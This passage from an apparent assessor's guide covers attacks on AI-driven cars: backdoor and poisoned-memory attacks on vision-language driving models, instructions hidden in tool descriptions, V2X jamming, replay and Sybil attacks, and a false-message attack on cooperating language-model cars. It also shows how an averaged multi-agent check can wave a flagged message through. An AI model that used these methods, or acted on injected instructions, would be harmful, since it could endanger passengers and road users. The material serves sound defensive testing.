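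For the example car, a mismatch between text and path is a reason to slow down or investigate, but the path itself still needs checking when the two agree. The length of the text is easier to use, because the operator can cap it and switch to a cautious plan if the model reaches the cap. After a crash, an investigator should treat the logged explanation as another model output, not as the reason for the model's action.

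### How a backdoor gets into a model

Garbled and contradictory commands affect a model while it is driving, but a backdoor attack begins during training:

1. The attacker chooses a trigger that test drivers are unlikely to meet, such as an object, a pattern or a phrase.
2. The attacker prepares poisoned examples, which pair the trigger with a bad answer, and mixes them with normal ones.
3. The model learns both rules: answer normally without the trigger, and badly with it.
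4. The car drives normally until someone puts the trigger in front of it.

An early demonstration on driving questions came from Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, who used everyday objects as triggers. Their attacker supplies the model to the carmaker and so has full control over its training. They trained two models that are now long out of date, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, on 3,000 poisoned images and the same 3,000 images without the trigger. In simplified form, the training minimised, over all the pairs,

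loss = −α log P(bad answer | image with trigger) − (1 − α) log P(normal answer | same image without trigger)

where α sets the balance between the two goals. The second term is what hides the backdoor, because it penalises any change in normal behaviour. When the team left out the normal images, the model gave the bad answer to at least 96% of ordinary scenes, which any tester would notice.

With both terms, the models gave the bad answer, to brake or accelerate suddenly, in 57 to 90% of street images with the trigger edited in and at most 3.7% of images without it. On photographs of real objects, LLaVA-1.5's rates were 65 to 92%, although some of these come from only 25 photographs. Its score on a general image-question benchmark fell by less than 0.3 points, from 79.8. All of these tests used still images, so they don't show what a moving car would do.

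*Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can alter only part of the training data. The trigger was a faint image laid over the camera picture to imitate a reflection. The poisoned examples taught the model to write a long, irrelevant preface before the correct answer, in order to delay the decision rather than make it wrong.

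The researchers poisoned 10% of the training images for Qwen2-VL 2B and LLaMA-Adapter 7B. The success rate, meaning how often the preface appeared, ranged from 0 to 46% depending on the model, the reflection and the preface. With one kind of reflection, raising the share of poisoned images from 5% to 20% increased LLaMA-Adapter's success rate from 3% to 71%.

Liu and colleagues measured the delay in words, not seconds. In one configuration, the average answer grew from 177 to 229 words. Longer answers would delay the car only if the planner waits for the text to finish, as it does when a model writes its explanation before its path. The overlays were also digital, so the study doesn't show that a real reflection in a shop window would set off the backdoor.

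Assessors shouldn't treat 5% contamination of training data as safe. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes backdoors that control a vision-language-action model's whole sequence of movements after an attacker has poisoned 1% of its training data. *BadDreamer* (2026) instead places the backdoor in a world model, a network that predicts the next video frames, so that a planner with no backdoor of its own acts on false predictions.

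### Poisoned memory

An attacker can get a similar effect without training anything if the car's software consults a memory. Such software converts the current situation into a list of numbers, finds the stored experiences with the most similar numbers and puts them in the prompt as examples:

action = LLM(q, E(q, D))

Here q is the current query, D is the memory and E(q, D) is the set of stored experiences most similar to q. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) searches for a trigger phrase that gives any query containing it an unusual embedding, the list of numbers used to measure similarity. Queries with the trigger then retrieve the attacker's entries, and other queries almost never do.

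The researchers tested this attack on Agent-Driver, a research driving agent with about 23,000 stored experiences, using GPT-3.5 and a version of Llama 3. They added 20 poisoned entries, less than 0.1% of the memory. The attacker must be able to write to the memory, know the component that computes the numbers or a similar one, and later get the trigger phrase into the car's query. In the example car, the phrase could arrive through any source that feeds the prompt.

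With the trigger present, all the retrieved examples were poisoned in 78 to 84% of cases, and the attack succeeded end to end in 55 to 60%. Without the trigger, the agent's accuracy stayed within a percentage point of normal. The "more than 80%" in the paper's summary is roughly the retrieval rate. An attack counted as an end-to-end success if the planned path deviated from the recorded one by more than a set amount over the next three seconds. The tests used recorded data, so no car crashed.

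Some of these successes may have had little to do with the poisoned memory. With an older attack that Chen and colleagues used for comparison, all the retrieved examples were poisoned in only 18.5% of cases, yet the end-to-end success rate was 37.8%. At least 19 percentage points of that rate must therefore come from cases where some retrieved examples were clean. The trigger phrase might disturb the planner by itself, or the planner might often exceed the limit without any attack. The paper gives no rate for clean runs on this measure, so readers can't tell how much of the 55 to 60% the poisoned memory caused.

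A poisoned memory doesn't need a trigger. Eslami and Yu tested their false-preference attack on a simulated car's Llama 3.1 assistant. Across eight scenarios, one harmless-sounding memory entry cut the target speed from 80–90 km/h to 30–60 km/h. The safety check approved these speeds, though a car driving at 40 km/h in 80 km/h traffic can cause a crash behind it.

An attacker may not need write access to the memory either. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports an attack called MINJA, in which ordinary queries induce an agent to save malicious records in its memory, and a later user's query retrieves them. The attack succeeded 76.8% of the time on average. Software that selects what to remember offers some protection. *MemPoison* (2026) finds that earlier attacks fail against such software, but the paper also aims to design an attack that gets past the selection.

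Driving agents may also choose software tools from a library by reading each tool's description. In *FuncPoison*, Long and Li (2025) hid instructions in those descriptions without changing the model or its prompts. They report attack success rates above 86% on Agent-Driver and another research system, AgentThink.

### What an assessor can check

Ordinary test drives are a poor way to find a backdoor because the attacker chooses a trigger that rarely occurs by chance. Suppose the trigger appears once in a million kilometres on average and works 70% of the time. A test fleet that drives 100,000 kilometres then has about a 7% chance of seeing the backdoor work at least once. Engineers would probably log a single unexplained manoeuvre as an ordinary error. Benchmark scores don't help much either, as the tiny drop in LLaVA-1.5's score shows.

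The origin of the data is a better starting point. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that developers often train these models on demonstrations from varied and possibly unvetted sources. The assessor should ask for a record of who supplied each batch, who labelled it and who could change it afterwards. For outside batches, the developer can compare a sample of the training paths with the original motion logs, which would expose an example that pairs a pedestrian with sudden acceleration.

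Some poisoned examples are easier to spot than others. A search for unusually long answers would find the ones Liu and colleagues used. But the poisoned entries in the Agent-Driver test were genuine examples in which stopping was correct, with only the trigger phrase added, so a reviewer looking for wrong actions would find none.

The record also has to cover any model used to train another. The agentic-security survey describes an attack in which a prompt injection corrupts a teacher model while it generates training examples, and the student model learns the bad behaviour from them. A carmaker that distils its onboard model from a downloaded teacher therefore has to check the teacher's output as carefully as data from any other supplier.

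A signed model file lets the car verify that it is loading exactly what the developer released, which stops someone from swapping the model in a workshop or during an update. But this doesn't help in the scenario that Ni and colleagues studied, where the supplier is the attacker and the signature on the poisoned model would be valid. The tool descriptions, the memory and the software that writes the prompt also need the same protection, which signing only the model's weights doesn't provide.

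In a trigger search, the tester looks for a backdoor by adding one object or phrase at a time to recorded scenes, running the model and checking whether the addition changes the path or delays the answer across many scenes. Testing 1,000 candidate objects in 50 scenes takes 50,000 runs, or 83 minutes at ten runs a second. A backdoor that works 65% of the time would show up in about 32 of the 50 scenes.

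The search takes much longer if the trigger has two parts. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines image and language triggers. Testing every pairing of 1,000 objects with 1,000 phrases would take 50 million runs, or 58 days on the same computer. A search covers only the triggers that testers include, so the assessor should record which ones were tested and not report the model as free of backdoors.

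The developer can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it. Ni and colleagues trained their poisoned LLaVA-1.5 further on clean images, and 3,000 were enough to bring the attack's success rate close to zero for the one trigger object they tried. They considered this impractical for companies that buy their models from others, but 3,000 images is a small number for a carmaker with its own test fleet. Nobody has shown that this works equally well on the larger models now in use.

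The simplest way to check the memory is to run the same scenes with it full and with it empty. A false preference like the one in Eslami and Yu's test would immediately appear as a difference in speed, but an entry that takes effect only after a trigger would not. The operator can limit the damage by recording the source of each entry, deleting old entries and keeping one passenger's notes out of another's trip.

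## Testing the radio link: jamming, delay, replay and false messages

The example car's prompt includes text made from V2X messages, and those messages can fail before any model reads them. They may never arrive, arrive too late, or arrive on time with false content. Most tests of these failures use simulation. Two of the studies below used real V2X units, one in a shielded laboratory and one on a closed track. None of the studies tested an attack on a public road.

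| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the receiver sees |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | A transmitter in range | Missing messages, from one vehicle or from all |
| Flooding | A device that can send a lot of traffic | A full channel or an overloaded computer, then late or missing messages |
| Delay | Control of a device that sends or forwards messages | Genuine content that is out of date |
| Replay attack | A receiver and a transmitter | A correctly signed message with an old time stamp |
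| False content | An enrolled device | A correctly signed, current message that is untrue |
| Sybil attack | Several valid certificates | Several vehicles where there is one or none |
| False satellite positioning | A transmitter that imitates navigation satellites | A wrong position or time for the car itself |

### Jamming and flooding

The two radio technologies differ in how easily an attacker can single out one vehicle. In cellular V2X, each vehicle picks a repeating time slot and keeps it for several messages, so an observer can predict when the next one will come. A vehicle using the Wi-Fi type, called DSRC in the United States, waits for a free channel before sending, so its timing is irregular. Twardokus and Rahbari (2022) explain this difference in *Vehicle-to-Nothing?* but measured only cellular V2X. According to Trkulja, Starobinski and Berry, the US communications regulator has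 adopted cellular V2X for vehicle safety messages.

Twardokus and Rahbari jammed the messages of one of two commercial units in a shielded laboratory. Without the attack, more than 99.85% of that unit's messages arrived. The attack cut delivery by 90% in under two seconds and left the other unit's messages largely unaffected. The devices were within two metres of each other, so the test doesn't show how far away an attacker could be.

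The second attack makes free slots look occupied, which crowds the other vehicles into the remaining ones. The laboratory test confirmed the first step, as a commercial unit avoided the attacker's slots for 116 minutes. In a simulation, the crowding caused the loss of up to 50% of messages across the channel.

A monitor that tracks only the overall delivery rate could miss targeted jamming. If 100 vehicles share a channel and one loses all its messages, the overall rate falls by one percentage point, about as much as ordinary collisions between messages can cause. The tester should therefore log the delivery rate for each sender.

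Delivery rates also leave out messages that a vehicle never got a slot to send. Ashik and Hossain (2026), in *Analyzing the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on C-V2X–Enabled Road Safety*, instead measured how old a receiver's newest information was. They simulated an attacker who takes up 90% of the available slots on a motorway. Only 84.68% of messages then met the 100-millisecond age limit for forward collision warnings, against a target of 99.99%, but the delivery rate did not reflect the shortage of slots.

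The attack may not explain the whole shortfall, because the paper compares the result with the target, not with an attack-free run. Its formula gives an average age of about 200 milliseconds even with no attacker and no lost messages, so the radio link might miss the target in normal use too.

Flooding can also overload the computer that processes the radio's messages. In *Real-World Evaluation of Protocol-Compliant Denial-of-Service Attacks*, Tine, Aldeen and colleagues (2025) drove a car at up to 25 mph towards a stationary one on a closed track. The moving car's V2X unit was supposed to warn of the collision.

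| Condition | Messages delivered | Average delay | Collision warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.2% | 35 ms | On time |
| Packet flood, shorter | 89.0% | 156 ms | Late |
| Packet flood, longer | 12.4% | 400 ms | None |
| Large messages, lower rate | 67.3% | 105 ms | Late |
| Large messages, higher rate | 41.5% | 180 ms | None |
| Both, lower rate | 28.7% | 250 ms | None |
| Both, higher rate | 10.2% | 420 ms | None |

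The paper's abstract describes an attack over the V2X radio channel, but according to its methods section, the flood entered through the receiver's ordinary internet-protocol connection and the safety channel carried only normal traffic. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated traffic can deprive the warning software of computing time, but not that a radio flood would do the same. The paper reports only one warning time per condition, which is not enough to estimate the typical delay.

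For the example car, the tester should flood every network input of the V2X computer and check that safety messages still get through. A faster processor may not solve the problem for long. *Future proofing Secure V2V Communication against Clogging DoS Attacks* (2024) argues that protection should be built into the units' design, partly because stronger cryptography will mean that genuine messages, too, take more computation to check.

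### When messages are late or missing

Whether a lost message matters depends on what the car does without it. *LAST-V2X* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested this for six safety functions in the CARLA simulator. It introduced faults rather than attacks, but a receiver often can't distinguish between them.

Each scenario ran with two versions of the same car, one acting on the degraded messages and the other on perfect information. A failure counted only if the first car failed and the second didn't, because wrong information is often harmless. In 60 of 112 scenes, the car made at least one decision while its information was wrong, but the messages caused a safety failure in only one scene.

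LAST-V2X sets a maximum age for the information each function uses: 0.3 seconds for forward collision and emergency-braking warnings, 0.5 seconds for crossing traffic, and 1 second for traffic signals. If *k* messages in a row are lost, the information reaches an age of at least

age = k × T + L

where T is the interval between messages and L is the normal transmission delay. With ten messages a second and a delay of 0.01 seconds, three lost messages give 0.31 seconds, just over the limit for a collision warning. The example car travels 4.3 metres in that time at 50 km/h. A traffic-signal function can lose nine messages before the tenth takes it over its limit.

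Even without an attack, congestion can leave several seconds between safety messages, as Liu, Luo and colleagues note in their 2023 position paper, *Waving the Double-Edged Sword*.

In the first run of 50 fault scenarios, only seven produced a failure caused by the messages. The simulated functions could detect most missing or late data and switch to a safe response. The red-light function, for example, stops at the line if it has no signal data. Messages that looked current but were wrong were more likely to change the car's behaviour.

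Whether an attack caused a failure depended on its timing. In one scenario, the signal message froze after the car had decided to stop, and the freeze caused no failure. When the freeze covered the moment of decision, the car drove through a red light. Adjusting the scenarios in this way raised the number of failures from 7 to 32 of 50, so a tester who tries only one arbitrary delay may pass a car too easily. Much of the search ran in a simplified simulator, and the safety functions follow simple rules, so 32 of 50 isn't an estimate of how often real cars would fail.

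A safe fallback can't help if the car doesn't know that it is missing anything. In another LAST-V2X experiment, a lead car braked hard, out of sight of the third car in the line. These are the results for the third car, over ten runs each:

| Condition | Time until the third car braked | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| The middle car relayed the warning | 1.49 s | 0 of 10 |
| The middle car did not relay it | 3.52 s | 7 of 10 |
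| The middle car had no V2X | 4.21 s | 9 of 10 |

The third car could not detect that a warning was missing, because it also receives no warning when the road ahead is clear. An attacker could cause the same failure by jamming the relay. The example car should therefore keep a following distance that is safe without any warning.

### What a signature proves

In the United States, V2X messages use the security standard IEEE 1609.2. Europe's ETSI TS 103 097 builds on the same format and adds its own rules for certificates and message types. Under either standard, a valid signature shows that an enrolled device sent the message and that it hasn't been altered. The certificate also limits what the device may send. For example, an ordinary car's certificate doesn't allow traffic-signal data. The signature also covers a time stamp, which is only as reliable as the sender's clock.

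The time stamp is the main protection against a replay attack. A copied message keeps its valid signature, but the receiver can detect the copy by checking its age. An attacker could also relay a message to another part of the city while its time stamp is still recent. The receiver then has to detect that the reported position is far from its own.

A valid signature doesn't show that a message's content is true, as van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2018) noted in *VeReMi*, which introduced a public dataset for detecting false messages. Signatures can't guarantee delivery either, because the security protocols for cellular V2X cover only the contents of messages, not the radio scheduling underneath (Twardokus and Rahbari, 2023, *Towards Protecting 5G Sidelink Scheduling in C-V2X Against Intelligent DoS Attacks*).

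Twardokus, Ponicki and colleagues (2021) warn in *Targeted Discreditation Attack against Trust Management in Connected Vehicles* that a receiver can't tell whether a failed signature check has a malicious cause. If a system automatically distrusts any vehicle whose signatures fail, an attacker could try to get an honest vehicle excluded.

### One false braking warning

Suppose the example car is driving at 50 km/h towards a bend. The road ahead is empty, but an attacker with an enrolled device sends a warning that a car has braked to a stop 60 metres away, just out of sight.

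| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the signature valid? | Yes, the attacker's device signed the message |
| Is the certificate valid and still trusted? | Yes, nobody has reported the device yet |
| May this sender report emergency braking? | Yes, any enrolled car may |
| Is the message recent? | Yes |
| Is the event on the taxi's route? | Yes, according to the reported position |
| Is the reported motion physically possible? | Yes, if the earlier messages describe a believable approach and stop |
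| Do the taxi's cameras and radar agree? | Unknown, because the bend blocks the view |
| Do other vehicles confirm it? | No, but most cars have no V2X radio |

The warning passes every check the car can complete. If the same message described a stopped car on a straight, open road, the radar would detect no car there, and the receiver could reject the message.

The car can still limit the harm by braking only as hard as the warning requires. To stop within 60 metres from 50 km/h, it needs to brake at only 1.6 metres per second squared. That is gentle enough for a following driver to react, and the car will still stop in time if the warning is true. Once the car can see that the road is clear, it can speed up again, so a false warning delays it by a few seconds. Braking at 8 metres per second squared in response to the message alone would create the rear-end risk that the attacker wanted.

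This response has to come from software that limits the effect an unconfirmed message can have. In the example car, the warning goes into the model's prompt, and a separate test must check what the model does with it.

### How well misbehaviour detection works

Misbehaviour detection looks for correctly signed messages that don't make sense. Simple detectors check whether a car reports a sideways jump or an impossible speed, while others learn from examples. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (Sedar and Kalalas, 2026) compares two learned detectors on VeReMi's simulated messages. One reads messages as a sequence and learns from rewards for correct decisions. The other, XGBoost, combines many decision trees. The F1 score measures how well a detector catches false messages and avoids false alarms, with 1 being perfect.

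| False or delayed data | Sequence detector, F1 | XGBoost, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same position repeated | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Position shifted by a fixed amount | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Random position | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random speed | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Correct data sent late | 0.82 | 0.55 |

Delayed messages were the hardest for both, probably because their contents are genuine and consistent with one another. Checking time stamps would catch old messages that are accurately stamped, but not messages from a sender who delays the data and then stamps it as new.

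The sequence detector's advantage disappeared when the attacker tried to evade it. For the random-speed case, Sedar and Kalalas simulated an attacker who hides manipulated values in gaps in the data. With 1% of the data missing, 72 to 74% of attempts got past the sequence detector, but fewer than 5% got past XGBoost. An assessor who chose between the detectors by their ordinary scores would have picked the one that was much easier to evade.

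Missing data can weaken detection even when the attacker does not try to evade it. When 20% of the values were missing at random, the sequence detector's score for a repeated position fell from 0.98 to 0.58. Testers should therefore try false messages and partial jamming together.

The high share of attackers in the test data also inflates these scores. In VeReMi, 30% of vehicles misbehave, according to *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024). A hypothetical detector might catch 95% of false messages and wrongly flag 1% of genuine ones. About 98% of its alarms would be correct if 30% of messages were false, but fewer than 1% would be correct if only one message in 10,000 were false. At that lower rate, a taxi that receives 500 messages a second would get about five false alarms every second. The assessor needs the false-alarm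 rate on ordinary traffic, which an F1 score doesn't provide.

### From false messages to collisions

Detection scores don't measure how undetected messages affect traffic. In *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026) tracked how false messages affected vehicle movements in a closed-loop simulation of the Wi-Fi type of radio. Of the 1,870 vehicles, 374 were attackers, and 150 others changed speed in response to messages.

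| Attack group | Collisions | Involving a vehicle acting on an attacked message |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 0 |
| False speed and motion | 105 | 17 |
| False identities and ghost vehicles | 76 | 7 |
| False position or disappearance | 74 | 1 |
| Flooding | 65 | 0 |
| Replayed or old data | 61 | 0 |
| False braking and junction messages | 60 | 1 |

Only the increase in collisions from false speed messages is large enough to stand out. The simulation used one traffic scenario and fixed random seeds, so differences of ten collisions or fewer could be due to chance. False braking messages led to only five braking commands in the whole run, so their low figure is little evidence that they are safe. Gaber and colleagues also switched off message security, so the replay result doesn't show how well a time-stamp check would work.

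In one of the false-speed collisions, a stationary car reported a speed above motorway speed. The car behind it accelerated and hit it two seconds later, at 6.57 metres per second. The simulator's normal safe-speed check was off while vehicles followed commands based on messages. A working radar and brake could have prevented this crash, because the stationary car was directly ahead.

The effects of a false report can also spread through vehicles that send accurate messages. In another sequence, a car moved off because of a false report and then broadcast its true movement, which led a second car to move off too. Misbehaviour detection would not have flagged the first car's broadcast, because it was accurate.

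### False identities and false positions

A Sybil attack can fool a receiver that accepts a warning when enough vehicles report it. To prevent tracking, a vehicle may hold several certificates that are valid at once. If the unit lets an attacker use them together, one device can appear as a line of cars that all report the same hazard.

The receiver can look for physical evidence instead. Signals from cars that report positions 100 metres apart shouldn't all arrive from the same direction, and radar should detect at least the nearest cars. Liu and colleagues describe a detector that roadside servers could use against Sybil attacks, but give no detection rate. The example car shouldn't brake harder for ten unconfirmed identities than for one.

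False satellite signals mislead a car about its own position. The car may then treat a warning for the next lane as applying to it. It will also broadcast the wrong position under a valid signature, so the false messages come from a legitimate vehicle. LAST-V2X allows a position error of 1.5 metres for its collision functions, less than half the width of a typical lane.

Satellite signals also supply the time. If a false signal sets the car's clock back, an old message can look recent and get past the defence against replay. The tester should shift position and time separately, in a shielded room or by feeding test signals directly into the receiver. The car should detect when its satellite position disagrees with its wheel sensors, cameras and map, and it should keep a second clock that can't jump. Liu and colleagues suggest that nearby vehicles could compare their raw satellite signals,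 but this again depends on a working radio link.

### The mobile-data link

The example car also exchanges data with the operator's servers, where a larger model or a human helper may advise it. This link can fail in its own ways. Liu and colleagues provide a good basis for testing it with their principle that each vehicle remains responsible for avoiding collisions when outside help is unavailable. They give no measurements, so the following figures are invented.

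A slow reply may describe a scene that no longer exists. Suppose the taxi has stopped beside a parked lorry, and a helper looks at the taxi's camera images and approves a path round the lorry. If two seconds pass between the image and the taxi's first movement, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second will have covered 2.8 metres, almost a lane width. The taxi should attach an expiry time to every request and check the approved path again with its own sensors.

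If the taxi **cannot reach the server**, it should still be able to finish its manoeuvre and, if necessary, stop somewhere safe. Stopping at once could leave it in the middle of a junction. The tester should cut the link before the trip and also at awkward moments, such as halfway through a turn.

An overloaded help desk can have the same effect as an outage. The average number of busy helpers is

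taxis × requests per taxi per hour × hours per request

If 200 taxis each ask for help once every two hours and a request takes one minute, fewer than two helpers are busy on average. If a citywide disruption makes every taxi ask once every five minutes, the operator needs 40 helpers. An attacker who can confuse many taxis at once could therefore disable the service without attacking the network.

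**An impersonated server or helper** is the most dangerous case. The car should verify the server's certificate and accept only replies tied to that car, that request and a short time window, so that nobody can reuse an old approval. These checks don't stop a dishonest employee or an intruder on the real server, so the tester should also send harmful advice from an authenticated test server. The car fails the test if it drives towards a pedestrian because a helper approved the move, even if the login was secure.

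### The tester's sequence

Testers should try jamming first, because a car that rejects a late or false message is left with no message. Detecting bad messages won't keep the car safe if it can't drive safely without the link. Testers should start with a simulator, cables or a shielded room, then move to a closed track, and should never jam public frequencies.

| Step | Test | Safe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
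| 1. Remove | Cut the link before the trip, during a manoeuvre and for single senders | The car drives on its own sensors, slows where its view is blocked and keeps a safe following distance |
| 2. Delay | Increase the delay until information passes its age limit, especially just before a decision | The car stops using old data and behaves as in step 1 |
| 3. Replay | Resend genuine messages later and in another place, with a correct clock and then a shifted one | The car rejects them and doesn't brake, accelerate or change lane because of them |
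| 4. Falsify | Send signed lies that the sensors can contradict, then lies that they can't, from one identity and from several | The car rejects the first kind and responds to the second only with gentle, reversible slowing |

At each step, the tester should also run the same traffic with correct information, as in LAST-V2X, to separate the effect of the messages from ordinary driving errors. The fourth step should also include true warnings, just as sign tests need genuine signs, because a car that ignores every V2X message would miss a vehicle that really has stopped round the bend.

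## Testing what the model does with other vehicles' messages

The false warning of a stopped car 60 metres ahead passed every check that the example car's receiver could complete. Its signature was valid because, as *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) points out, a compromised vehicle can sign false data just as it signs any other data. The warning now becomes a line of text in the model's prompt, and the car's response depends on the model.

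Conventional safety functions follow fixed rules. In the simulation by Gaber and colleagues, an emergency-braking warning outranks other requests to change speed, and every request expires after a limited time. A language model has no such rules unless other software adds them. It might ignore the warning, brake far too hard, or give more weight to another car's message than to its own car's camera. Tests of how models handle these messages have so far used simulators and recorded or synthetic data.

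### Why researchers want cars to exchange sentences

Standard safety messages give a vehicle's position, speed and heading, but not why it is slowing or what it will do next. Cars could share more by sending camera images or the internal features of their neural networks. But images use a lot of bandwidth, and one maker's features are usually useless to another maker's network.

In *Automated Vehicles Should be Connected with Natural Language*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that plain language avoids both problems. In one of their examples, a car reports in less than 100 bytes that it is slowing down because of an unsteady cyclist on the right shoulder. A human driver, a remote operator or any car with a suitable model could use the message.

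Limited bandwidth is a reason to send text instead of images, but not instead of a numerical list of detected objects, which by the paper's own comparison also fits easily into a V2X message. The better argument for text is that such a list leaves out intentions and reasons.

To test this, the same group built a system in which GPT-4o-mini drove two cars through ten scenarios in the CARLA simulator (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *LangCoop*). Each message combined numbers, such as position and speed, with sentences about the scene, nearby objects, the car's goal and its intentions. The driving score, averaged over the two cars, was 12 with no messages, 23 with shared images and 39 with language messages. The language messages were 1.8 kilobytes each, compared with 43.1 for the images.

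In one LangCoop scenario, a car had planned to keep driving but slowed down because the car ahead sent a message that it was slowing. The system is supposed to work that way, but a false message could have the same effect.

Few groups have worked on this. *CoopReflect* (2025), which introduces another closed-loop simulator for cars that exchange sentences, calls the area "relatively underexplored".

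### What is lost when numbers become sentences

A numeric field has a unit and a permitted range. The receiver can reject an impossible speed, or compare the reported speed with the change in position between two messages. It can't run either check on a text description such as "a red vehicle nearby in front".

The sentence also describes the scene from the sender's viewpoint, and the sender's left may be the receiver's right. SafeCoop, a later system from the LangCoop group, therefore uses a language model to turn each description into a distance and an angle. It then uses ordinary geometry to recalculate these from the receiver's position, and a language model writes a new sentence. In a published example, the software converts "nearby" to 4 metres, with a confidence of only 0.3. The example car needs about 12 metres for an emergency stop from 50 km/h, so it could stop in time if the sender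 meant 15 metres, but not if the sender meant 4.

Free text also weakens the limits on what each sender may report. Even if an ordinary car's certificate bars it from sending traffic-signal data, the car can still send text saying that the light is green. The receiver needs a separate rule for such claims.

Yang and colleagues warn that a misleading but coherent description may produce no numerical anomaly for a physics-based check to find. They suggest translating intentions back into physical quantities. For example, a car about to change lanes should gain sideways speed and get closer to the lane boundary. This works for claims about motion, but it wouldn't help with a false report that a road is closed.

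Gao and colleagues answer the objection about precision by saying that a sentence can include exact distances where they matter, and that a general warning is often enough to make a car slow down. Their reply on security is much less developed. They concede that a shared language may create new risks, and suggest that cars copy human habits, such as following instructions only from a police officer with valid credentials. They also accept that numbers could accompany the sentences, which would give a receiver something to check even if it couldn't check the words.

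Other cars can influence a model's decisions even when they don't send it text. *LACO* (Chen, Wu and Lee, 2026) has cars share parts of their models' internal state instead, because writing sentences takes time and loses information. When cars shared the state from all layers, one could brake for a hazard visible only to the other, even though its own lane was clear. *LACO* now shares only the early layers, before the model has begun to settle on an action.

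### Four attacks on cars that talk

The most complete test of language messages under attack comes from Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *SafeCoop*. Four cars drove through 32 critical scenarios in CARLA, exchanging LangCoop-style messages within 200 metres. GPT-4.1-mini, which newer models have since replaced, drove all four. The team tested four types of attack:

- **Dropped messages.** Parts of messages, or all messages between two cars, failed to arrive.
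- **Delayed or replayed messages.** The receiver got an old message instead of the current one, or along with it.
- **False content.** The attacker invented hazards, moved objects, inserted unsafe or vague instructions, or changed the sender's reported position and speed.
- **Forged identities.** Cars that didn't exist sent messages too. The team combined this Sybil attack with false content.

The last three columns of the table give collisions per kilometre.

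| Condition | Driving score | Route completed | Pedestrians | Vehicles | Fixed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages, no attack | 55.94 | 72.07% | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| No radio | 34.72 | 55.71% | 0.65 | 1.04 | 0.75 |
| Dropped messages | 39.60 | 58.02% | 0.88 | 1.49 | 0.48 |
| Delayed or replayed | 42.30 | 58.08% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| False content | 30.31 | 42.63% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
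| False content, forged identities | 35.13 | 49.32% | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.10 |

False content lowered the driving score the most, from 55.94 to 30.31. Cars with no radio scored 34.72, so by this measure the cars receiving false content would have done better to ignore all messages.

Most of the fall came from unfinished routes. If only the share of the route completed had changed, the score would still have dropped to about 33. The rest came from the penalty factor, which covers more than dangerous driving. In this version of the score, a car that runs out of time or drives too slowly also has its score multiplied by 0.70.

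The false content included both lies and instructions, and Gao and colleagues don't report separate scores for them. An assessor therefore can't tell whether the cars treated made-up hazards as real or followed instructions they should have ignored, and these two faults need different defences.

### What the collision figures can support

Under false content, vehicle collisions rose only from 0.51 to 0.55 per kilometre. The paper's main text doesn't give the unit, but an appendix defines all three collision figures as rates per kilometre. This matters because the attacked cars covered much less of their routes. Multiplying each rate by the share of the route completed gives a rough figure per kilometre of planned route:

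| Condition | Vehicle collisions per km | Share completed | Per planned km |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| False content | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Dropped messages | 1.49 | 0.58 | 0.86 |

For the same planned trip, then, false content led to fewer collisions with vehicles, probably because the cars drove less. The 46% fall in driving score is therefore not evidence that false messages make cars crash into each other. False content did raise collisions with pedestrians and fixed objects, and the combined rate for all three types of collision rose from 1.03 to 1.41 per kilometre. Cars with no radio had a higher driving score than cars that received false messages, but also more collisions, at 2.44 per kilometre.

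Dropping messages lowered the driving score less, to 39.60, but almost tripled vehicle collisions to 1.49 per kilometre, compared with 1.04 for cars with no radio. The model may have treated the absence of a warning as a sign that the road was clear, whereas a car with no radio doesn't rely on warnings. The paper gives no margins of error, so some of the difference could also be due to chance.

The paper doesn't give the total distance driven either, so readers can't turn the rates into counts. If the cars covered 25 kilometres in each condition, the rise from 0.51 to 0.55 would mean one extra collision.

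These results are useful for showing which attacks stop the cars and which lead to collisions, but the rates don't predict how often a real taxi would crash. The simulated cars drove poorly even without an attack, with about one collision per kilometre.

### Three agents that check the messages

SafeCoop also includes a defence, in which three agents built on a stronger model, GPT-4.1, check each sender's messages:

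1. **The firewall agent** looks for harmful information and malicious intent in the text.
2. **The perception agent** compares the text with the receiving car's front-camera image, making allowances for things the camera can't see.
3. **The consensus agent** compares the message with those from other cars, with the receiving car's own description, and with the sender's previous messages.

Each agent gives a score from 1 to 5, where a higher score means more suspicion. The software averages the three:

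s = (firewall + perception + consensus) / 3

If s is above 2.5, the car discards the sender's messages.

The firewall agent scores a message by its most suspicious field, so one dangerous field is enough to raise the alarm. But averaging this score with those of the other two agents makes the alarm much less effective. If the firewall agent gives the maximum score of 5 and the other two give 1, s = 7/3, or 2.33, and the car accepts the message. This could easily happen with a hazard reported round a corner, where the camera can't check the report and no other car has a view. A carmaker could fix this by letting any one agent block a message, but this would cause more false alarms.

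When messages contained false content, the defence raised the driving score from 30.31 to 51.27, close to the 55.94 without an attack. Again, most of the gain came from completing more of the route (63%, up from 43%). Vehicle collisions fell slightly, from 0.55 to 0.49 per kilometre. Against delayed and replayed messages, the defence raised the score only from 42.30 to 46.26. With the firewall agent alone, the score was 41.00, slightly lower than with no defence.

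More checking didn't always reduce collisions. When the attacker combined false content with forged identities, cars protected only by the firewall agent had 0.43 vehicle collisions per kilometre, compared with 0.65 for cars protected by all three agents. The driving score was still higher with all three agents because the cars got further.

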